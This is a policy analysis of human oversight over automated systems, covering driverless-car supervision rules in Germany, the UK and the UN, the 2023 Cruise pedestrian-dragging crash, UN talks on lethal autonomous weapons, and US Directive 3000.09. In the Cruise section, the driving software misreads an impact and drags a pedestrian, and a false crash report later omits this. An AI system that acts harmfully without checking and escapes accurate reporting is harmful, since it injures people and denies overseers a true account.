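The UN texts regulate the vehicle and its manufacturer. Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention lets each country decide whether anyone must watch over the vehicle while it is in use, and Germany and the UK have decided differently.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. A natural person, the "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*), must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Despite the name, the law does not require this person to watch continuously. If, for example, a parked van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops, proposes a way round and sends data about the scene, and the supervisor decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and must not carry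 it out if it would endanger someone. If the radio link fails, the car must stop safely.

Unusual manoeuvres therefore need the supervisor's approval, and since the car is already stationary, a slow answer mostly causes a traffic jam. Deactivation is more urgent. The supervisor must act without delay once the vehicle signals the need, and the vehicle must give that signal with "sufficient" time in reserve. The Act gives no figure in seconds and does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

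The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead defines when nobody is supervising. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that needed a remote worker ready to press a stop button would not count as self-driving. The Act holds an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives.

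Some of these vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to drive but is not driving. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must be qualified and ready to respond to a transition demand. Under *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, such a person should intervene within a time suited to whatever else they are allowed to do. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator, which can be a company, takes general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The full regime has not started yet.

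| Role | What the person or body must be able to do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| UN fallback user | Take over the driving from inside the vehicle | Within the time the system allows |
| German technical supervision | Approve or reject a proposed manoeuvre, deactivate the vehicle, and contact passengers after a fallback stop | Without delay once the vehicle signals, with no figure in seconds |
| UK user-in-charge | Take over after a transition demand | Within the period the vehicle gives |
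| UK licensed operator | Detect and respond to problems during a journey | The Act sets no figure |

Neither country relies on a remote human to prevent a collision. This is realistic, but it means that "supervision" in the German Act means less than a passenger might assume. In Japan, an operator may also have to designate a person who can travel to the scene of an accident, which neither country includes in this list.

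### What a remote supervisor could have done in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 11 km/h, before stopping again with her underneath.

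In its recall notice the following month, Cruise said the car moved the second time because the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and, as programmed, tried to get the car out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

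The dragging was itself a fallback manoeuvre. If the car sped up steadily to 11 km/h over 6 metres, the dragging would have lasted about four seconds. In the video experiment by Lu and colleagues, people needed at least 7 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars were. A remote worker alerted as the car began to move would probably still have been working out what the cameras showed when the dragging ended. The German rules on approval would not obviously have helped, because under them a vehicle brings itself to a safe stop without first asking the technical supervision.

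It would have worked to have the car stay where it was after any impact until a person had looked at the pictures, because the supervisor would then have needed no fast reactions. Cruise moved toward this default in its recall, changing the software so that cars would remain stationary after certain collisions. A car that waits after every scrape may block an ambulance, but a blocked lane is usually easier to put right than an injury.

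Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, an accusation Cruise disputed. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false crash report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. For monitoring after sale, the new UN texts also rely on manufacturers to investigate and report their own incidents. They require the vehicle to record safety data, which makes an omission easier to discover, but only if someone asks for the recording.

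### One assistant for many cars

Remote staff mostly deal with slower problems. In November 2023 Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Twenty cars that each need help 3 per cent of the time would take up 60 per cent of one assistant's time on average. If their requests were independent, two or more cars would need help at once about 12 per cent of the time. A large pool of assistants can handle these overlaps.

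A group of supervisors has more difficulty handling requests that share a cause, because they arrive together. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent a burst of requests for confirmation. Waymo acknowledged that the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The staffing formula from the container port gives the right number of supervisors for an ordinary day, but supervisors matter most during unusual disruptions.

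Regulators are still working out what to call these workers. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed in 2026, describes remote intervention as support for "tactical functions" while the system continues to perform the entire driving task. This description is awkward because tactical functions, such as deciding when to pass a parked van, are part of the driving task. It works if the human only advises and the system decides, but it becomes doubtful when the car will not move until the human agrees.

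The classification determines which duties apply. California's 2026 rules distinguish a remote driver, who may drive the vehicle, from a remote assistant, who only gives guidance. The state dropped a plan to require a permit for each assistant, but manufacturers must still train assistants, ensure they are qualified and keep records. The UK has suggested that the UN texts might need new requirements for a vehicle that doesn't receive the remote support it expects. German law covers this case at least when the radio link breaks.

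### Control by design or a substitute for control

Supporters of the new approach can argue that control has moved to the people who design and approve the vehicle. The Cruise case gives them some support. Long before that night, engineers had decided what a car should do after a side impact. Their decision determined what happened, and they later changed it for the whole fleet, whereas no human driver could correct a mistake in hundreds of cars at once. The case also meets Baum and Laux's condition for settings fixed in advance, that someone can inspect the results and revise the limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition leads to the manufacturer, provided that some identifiable person there understood the system. Tracing may become harder if regulators accept Britain's idea of approving the driving system separately from the vehicle, since British officials themselves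 list unclear legal responsibility among the drawbacks.

On the other view, liability and statistics have replaced control. Nobody chose to drag the pedestrian, and nobody could have prevented it once the car had misread the impact. Under a benchmark based on a careful driver, some deaths are acceptable if the total is low enough. The law then determines who pays. In Great Britain, an insurer must compensate the victim directly when an insured self-driving car causes a crash. In Texas, the automated system counts as the operator, but the owner generally receives the traffic ticket, even though the owner may have had no influence over how the car drove.

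Each account fits a different kind of event. When engineers foresaw a situation and chose the car's response, they controlled it, even if they chose badly. When the car meets something nobody anticipated, the safety case can show only that such events should be rare and that the car will probably stop. Monitoring lets engineers choose a response for the next time, but only after someone has been harmed. A regulator has real control over the next accident if it can suspend a fleet within days, but very little if it relies on an annual summary.

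In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, cautiously welcomed the new rules. It called them the beginning of an evolving framework, said the true test would be experience on the road, and insisted that responsibility must not pass to the user while the system is driving. The UN is already planning amendments. A new working group meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 to start on them, and its proposals are due by January 2029. By then, Regulation 185 could have been in force for two years, and vehicles on the road could be handing over control under wording that five of the negotiators already want to change.

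## The UN weapons talks and the retreat from meaningful human control

The UN's rules for driverless vehicles rely on decisions that engineers make long before a journey begins. Governments have found it much harder to agree on a similar arrangement for weapons. Since 2014 they have been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and attack targets without a human operator intervening. They have repeatedly disagreed about what a person must still be able to do once such a weapon is active.

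The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces them to a 2013 decision to hold an informal meeting of experts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) replaced the informal meetings in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The group adopts its reports by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block wording that all the others want.

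Under that rule, a phrase stays in the text only if every government accepts it, and governments sometimes accept a phrase because they read it differently. Not every government has accepted "meaningful human control", which Article 36 promoted in 2013. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still use it, but the expert group's recent drafts use other words. During the group's last session, two organisations held a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the programme published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

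### Five versions of the requirement

The parties agreed on a set of guiding principles in 2019. They accepted that "human responsibility" for decisions to use weapons and force "must be retained" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can call back.

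In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more ambitious task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in UN, 2025). The diplomats therefore had to write clauses without knowing whether the result would be a treaty or a list of recommendations. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" between rounds. The version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) dealt with human control in two paragraphs of its third part. In the draft report of 7 July 2026, the requirement became paragraph 36.

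| Version | Main phrase | How people are to exercise control |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "Human responsibility" | Not specified |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Through five measures that states "should" take, among others |
| Draft report, July 2026 | "Human judgement and control" | Through four measures, and not necessarily by constant direct control |
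| Chair's suggestions, debated in the final week | "Control and human judgment" | "Directly or indirectly", provided they determine that the use will comply with the law |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | "Control and human judgment", as the Chair and Türkiye described it | In ways that the text specifies, according to the Chair |

"Meaningful" suggests a minimum below which a person's role no longer counts as control, although nobody has agreed where it lies. "Context-appropriate" suggests no such minimum and lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances.

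The December text also described control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, in particular international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL, the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions in attack. If control is needed only to secure compliance, a government could argue that it needs less control as its machines get better at complying. That argument would not weaken a requirement based on the view that a person should decide about killing.

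### "Control" without "human" in front of it

Delegates argued at length about the Chair's change of word order in the final week. In "human judgement and control", "human" naturally applies to both nouns, while in "control and human judgment" it applies only to "judgment". The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one debate, records the main arguments.

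Israel supported the change because people could easily read the old phrase as requiring ongoing control while the weapon operates. It said people might instead exercise judgement through system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom called human mechanisms only "one facet" of the controls needed to comply with IHL. It gave priority to human judgement about the law, which measures of control then put into effect. On that view, a software boundary that stops a weapon from leaving a valley counts as control, even though no person is acting when the weapon reaches the edge.

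Pakistan replied that people draw such boundaries, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. It added that if the text attached "human" to judgement but not to control, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway called the new order "already a major concession". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, asked the group to link "human" to both words.

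The new word order apparently prevailed. On 4 September, Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, and the Chair used the same phrase when he presented the adopted report the following week, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch paraphrases the result as "human control and judgment", which is closer to what it had asked for.

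The practical effect depends on the next sentence of the draft text. The Chair's suggested version said that "human beings" exercise the control, which rules out Pakistan's worst case. But it allowed them to do so "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh and Nigeria both warned that indirect control might become nominal. The word order alone would not settle whether someone who approved a mission six hours ago is still in control.

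### Chain of command, limits and intervention

The list of measures is more specific, and is the part an officer or an engineer could use. In the December version, the first measure required states to operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command and control. A human had to assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and states had to give due regard to ethics. The text does not specify whether the human assesses each target, each mission or the weapon in general.

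The second measure required those responsible for using the weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including by limiting in advance the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It set no figures for these limits, but a difference in duration alone can matter a great deal. Suppose a commander checks that a road is free of civilians and then releases a weapon. If the weapon stays active for 10 minutes, a bus travelling at 60 km/h can reach the area only from within 10 km. If it stays active for six hours, the bus could have set out 360 km away, and the check gives the commander very little information about what the weapon will encounter.

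The Chair's suggestions dropped the number of engagements, since "scale of operation" arguably covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of attacks is a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong object in 2 per cent of its attacks and the errors are independent:

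chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

Over 40 attacks, the chance of at least one error is 55 per cent. If the weapon must stop for authorisation after five attacks, the chance of an error before that pause is about 10 per cent. Real errors often share a cause, such as an unfamiliar type of civilian truck, and may then come one after another. This makes an early pause more valuable, because someone could notice the first mistake before the weapon repeats it.

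Under the third measure, the system could not significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. This protects the other limits, which the weapon could otherwise change. The July draft kept the idea, which Human Rights Watch says ensures that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that lawful software updates might occur within fixed constraints without anyone being involved at the time. Türkiye accepted the final clause on the understanding that the weapon may still navigate and protect itself within parameters a human has already authorised.

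Under the fourth measure, states were to ensure that people could deactivate LAWS "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons had mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The "and/or" allows a weapon that nobody can deactivate, provided it eventually disables itself. The Hague Convention of 1907 took a similar approach to drifting mines. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person who launches such a weapon is a gate at launch but has no switch afterwards.

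A fifth measure would have confined LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", but it was gone by July, leaving four on the list. The ICRC wanted to restore the restriction on targets and limit them to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change status while a weapon is searching for it.

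Delegates also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. The ICRC said all the measures were necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied, and that they reflected existing military practice. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel suggested that measures "can include, where appropriate" those listed. Norway praised the Chair's opening words because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and Pakistan preferred this wording to letting states choose among the measures. The compromise helped produce a text, but two armies could follow very different practices and both say they comply.

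### Whether control can end at launch

Ireland proposed the main alternative to the Chair's wording. It would require people to judge whether the use of the weapon complied with IHL and to remain able to act on that judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds.

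Singapore is right about how little time air defence allows. A missile that appears 12 km away and flies at 800 metres per second arrives in 15 seconds. If the defenders must fire at least 9 seconds before impact, people have 6 seconds to notice the missile, understand what it is and act. With 20 missiles approaching at once, they have no realistic chance of considering each one. But an attack drone that circles over a road for six hours leaves plenty of time for someone to call it off, so the air defence example supports an exception for fast defensive systems better than a general rule.

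Norway read the Irish proposal differently. It argued that if the law requires a judgement at a certain point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point, but they need not control it constantly. Norway relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires constant care to spare civilians. The same article requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If nobody receives information from the weapon after launch, nothing can become apparent to them, and the duty to cancel has little practical effect.

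Pakistan identified a second problem in the Chair's draft, which said that people exercised control "provided they determine" in advance that the attack would comply with the law. On a literal reading, an honest prediction would satisfy the paragraph even if nobody could constrain what the weapon then did. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander may be diligent and still lack that ability. Israel objected to the same words for the opposite reason, because they might require a human determination for each use, which it said IHL does not demand.

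The ICRC took a less absolute position at the meeting than its public appeals for human control might suggest. It said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. People can partly control those effects in advance by limiting targets, time and area. The ICRC and Israel therefore both accepted control without continuous supervision, but they differed over whether the limits are obligatory and whether someone must assess the particular attack.

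### Which weapons paragraph 25 covers

A rule on control applies only to weapons within its scope. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, quoted by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a LAWS as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" and "capable of" identifying, selecting and attacking a target, with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. This wording requires all three functions, whereas the wording the group provisionally agreed on in November 2024 was "identify and/or select, and engage".

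According to the UN transcript, the Chair put several understandings on record on 4 September. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including how the system engages a target. The system's design purpose or primary function does not matter, and the group had considered and rejected proposals to make either a criterion. An air defence system whose operators normally approve every shot would therefore fall within paragraph 25 if it also had an automatic mode that could kill people.

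A test based on what a weapon can do is harder to evade than one based on how it is ordinarily used, because a manufacturer cannot avoid it by adding a confirmation button that the operator can turn off. The traffic conventions take the opposite approach, since Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention applies only while a vehicle is using its automated driving system. This works for a permission, but a state could easily evade a restriction on weapons if the restriction depended on which mode the state said it was using.

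The Chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If officers find a column of six tanks and send a weapon that chooses which one to hit, the weapon apparently falls outside the characterisation. If they tell it to find and attack any tank in a valley, it falls inside. The distinction is sensible, since in the first case people have seen what they are attacking. But the same weapon might be capable of both missions, so the exception seems to depend on how people use a system, despite the Chair's emphasis on what it can do.

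Sari's main criticism is of the phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" in earlier drafts. Sari reads the earlier phrase as covering only components the weapon needs in order to work. A weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the weapon system under that wording. The Chair said the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together in a much looser arrangement.

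Modern forces increasingly connect sensors, software and weapons in networks. A drone may spot a vehicle, a distant computer may classify it, and the closest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so Sari concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which components make up the autonomous weapon. The word "capable" adds to the difficulty, because a sensor might count as a component merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

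Sari does not think the breadth is necessarily a flaw. Under a narrow definition, a state could split an autonomous weapon into separate parts and deny that any of them qualified. But the breadth makes the control paragraph harder to apply. A chain of command can supervise a missile battery fairly easily. It is less clear who must anticipate the effects of a network when different units own the drone, the software and the launcher, and none of them knows beforehand which parts an attack will use.

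### What disappeared on the last day

The group completed its report in the early hours of 5 September. The report is dated 4 September because the Chair had suggested that the meeting "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late while officially meeting a deadline. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer referred to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weakening the text.

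IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a more detailed account by the Washington Post. On the last day, US and Russian diplomats worked on changes to the text for almost 15 hours, after the UN had switched off its cameras and civil society observers had left at the organisers' request. According to the Post, they removed the requirements for predictable and reliable operation, the reference to ethics, and a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, while the US and Russian delegations had about ten lawyers each.

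The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to its questions. Public statements support some of its account. Austria told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that a few delegations had brought changes "at last minute", some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. It did not name the delegations. Human Rights Watch confirms most of the deletions and names the same two countries as the Post. The Post is the main source for the claim that a provision on human review of targets was removed. The December text did not explicitly require review of each target. Its first measure included only human assessment of legal obligations, and the missing provision may have been a version of that. Israel had openly asked the group to cut the same sub-paragraph down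 to its first sentence, saying that it mixed too many concepts.

Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were recent additions to the text when they were removed by 4 September. The December version contained none of these terms. They appeared in paragraph 39 of the July draft, and Mexico welcomed the introduction of three of them on 2 September, according to the UN's *6th Meeting* (2026).

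Predictability lets a commander foresee what the weapon will do, and reliability means the weapon does it consistently. The July draft also prohibited any use of LAWS whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A weapon that behaves unpredictably would probably fail that test anyway, so deleting the word may change the legal position less than campaigners fear. The deletion does remove a separate requirement that engineers would have had to meet before an officer received the weapon. The Chair said the adopted text still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances.

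Traceability and explainability are harder to replace. They let an investigator reconstruct which data and decisions led to an attack, and why the system chose that target. Without them, a state may still be responsible for an unlawful strike, but a court may be unable to tell whether the commander misjudged the situation, the software misclassified an image or someone entered the wrong coordinates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that someone could have understood the system's abilities and effects, which an investigator will struggle to show without being able to reconstruct the attack.

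Accounts of the change in applicable law differ slightly. Human Rights Watch says the final text narrows its scope from all international law to IHL. The Chair described the text as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles a US proposal from earlier in the week. Norway had said that proposal would also cover human rights law, to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. If the Chair's description is accurate, a future court could still choose the broader reading.

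### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control an important element of complying with IHL, but said that states themselves should decide its specific forms and methods. Russia can therefore endorse human control while rejecting any rule that would define it. It also argued that LAWS offer considerable advantages and can reduce the harmful effects of attacks.

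The United States has likewise argued that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Other delegations' replies during the debate indicate that it wanted the text to say that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. It also seems to have wanted the text to specify that people weigh the relevant factors in good faith, on the information reasonably available at the time. IHL generally judges commanders on that basis, and they should not be expected to know what nobody could have told them. But a commander who chooses an autonomous weapon that sends back little information will also have less knowledge for a court to hold against them.

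Türkiye made its acceptance of the report conditional on several understandings. It took the references to control and human judgement to create no new legal standard beyond IHL, and not to require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It read "must" as reflecting existing obligations and as applying to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also maintained that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The Chair agreed to put the statement on the record, so anyone who later claims that the report established a common duty of control will have to address it.

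Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. It wanted legal clarity because many national interpretations could undermine international law. It called the level of ambition "quite below our expectations" but accepted the report as a basis for negotiating a protocol. It warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining issues.

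The ICRC and the campaigners want rules that go beyond existing IHL, most importantly a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed clause would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC doubts that such a weapon could be used in realistic combat without a significant risk of violating IHL, because a machine would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians and recognise when a soldier was wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

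*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. It treats a user's working knowledge of the system as part of that control, which is why the coalition cared about clear interfaces and training as well as stop buttons. The claim about responsibility is too strong as a statement of law, since states can be liable for weapons they failed to control. It is more persuasive about individuals, because convicting a commander of a war crime normally requires proof of what the commander knew or intended.

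Russia and its allies in the debate reasonably argue that IHL already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine selects the target. But the rules on precautions depend on someone being able to make decisions as an attack develops, and governments disagree about what those rules require when a state buys a weapon that makes this impossible. The diplomats spent the final week on that question, which a general statement that IHL applies does not answer.

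### The November mandate

At their review conference in November 2026, the parties had to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70). By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

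Majority support was not enough to open treaty negotiations. The attempt to agree on them failed because of Russian objections just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist also cites US opposition and reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms.

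The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on LAWS. The parties will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is complete. This mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, which covered only elements of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

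The undecided legal form may affect the drafting. Governments can accept demanding language more easily in a text that does not bind them, but those that fear it may become a treaty have reason to weaken each clause now. Every party will keep its veto over the wording and the form. Until the parties agree, each government decides for itself, within existing IHL, how people control its weapons, which is what Russia asked for in September.

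## The US weapons directive and human review of targets in war

At the UN talks, the United States argued that existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. Its military has had a written policy on them since 2012. That policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department but is not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

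### What the directive asks for

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the central sentence of the original directive (Department of Defense, 2012) but changes "shall" to "will". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *Noteworthy* that the revision was the first major update.

The directive's central sentence is about design, so a weapon can comply by giving people the opportunity to exercise judgement, even if an officer then approves an attack without thinking. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

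The directive's design rules require a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from the operator before continuing. The UN paragraphs on control have no equivalent to this clear rule about what happens when the human does nothing. The operator's display must also show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

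The directive requires testing in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement, and must keep checking that operators and commanders understand the system's limits. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not specify minimum thresholds, but leaves a senior official to oversee how they are set.

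Changes to the software after the main operational tests require further testing, which is harder to arrange for machine learning than for a conventional missile. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain that testing one version of a model may take longer than developing the next, and that a small change in training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour. If a company retrains its software every month and testing takes three months, the army must use either software that is three versions old or software that has not been fully tested. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development.

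The most demanding safeguard is the senior review. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They have to verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

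### Weapons that do not need the senior review

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it needs no senior review.

As in the UN text's exception, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation that its reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. At 30 km/h, each tank could be anywhere within 10 km of its earlier position, an area of 314 square kilometres. If the drones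 search that area for individual tanks, they are arguably selecting targets for themselves, although the brigade launched them as semi-autonomous weapons.

The directive also exempts from senior review some weapons that defend against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise these weapons, they must be for local defence, and their targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. The 2012 version of the exemption covered only the defence of crewed platforms and installations. The 2023 version extends it to the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles.

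These weapons must still allow for appropriate human judgement and let the operator intervene to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That phrase sets a time limit without specifying a number of seconds, and the test is strict if the Pentagon takes it literally. If the operator cannot react before the missile hits, the weapon does not meet the definition of an operator-supervised system and loses the exemption.

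Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials would not say which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. Withholding this information may protect military secrets, but it also prevents anyone outside the department from learning from actual decisions what counts as an "appropriate" level of judgement.

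### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The drafters chose "judgement" over "control" because they wanted a standard that autonomous weapons could meet. "Control" suggests that a person operates the weapon directly, and a missile that finds its own target after launch would fail that standard. Judgement requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A person who assesses the area and decides to deploy the weapon can satisfy the requirement, and the weapon may then operate without a human in the loop.

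The United States deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. Tan reports that in 2016 the US mission to the UN said the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the wording recognises the value of human judgement, but criticises both versions of the directive for leaving the phrase ambiguous. The Pentagon wrote the phrase, decides what it requires and does not disclose the results, so critics have little to check its decisions against.

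The United States made a better argument for "judgment" in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. It wrote that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if the operator only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. Article 36 had used almost the same example to defend the word "meaningful", so both sides agreed that pressing a button by reflex was not enough.

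US allies use different terms. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one defence publication and "meaningful human control" in another, while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### The dispute with Anthropic and the revision of June 2026

In early 2026 the wording became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He said they might one day be necessary, but that current AI models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon insisted that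 it be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

OpenAI then announced its own agreement and published some of the wording. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Unlike Anthropic's restriction, which depended on what the machine does, this clause depends on what other rules require. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement rather than control and permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so on a literal reading the clause may exclude very little. OpenAI also said that its models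 would run only in the cloud. That is a practical obstacle to installing them in a drone that must work without a data link, but it does not stop them from recommending targets.

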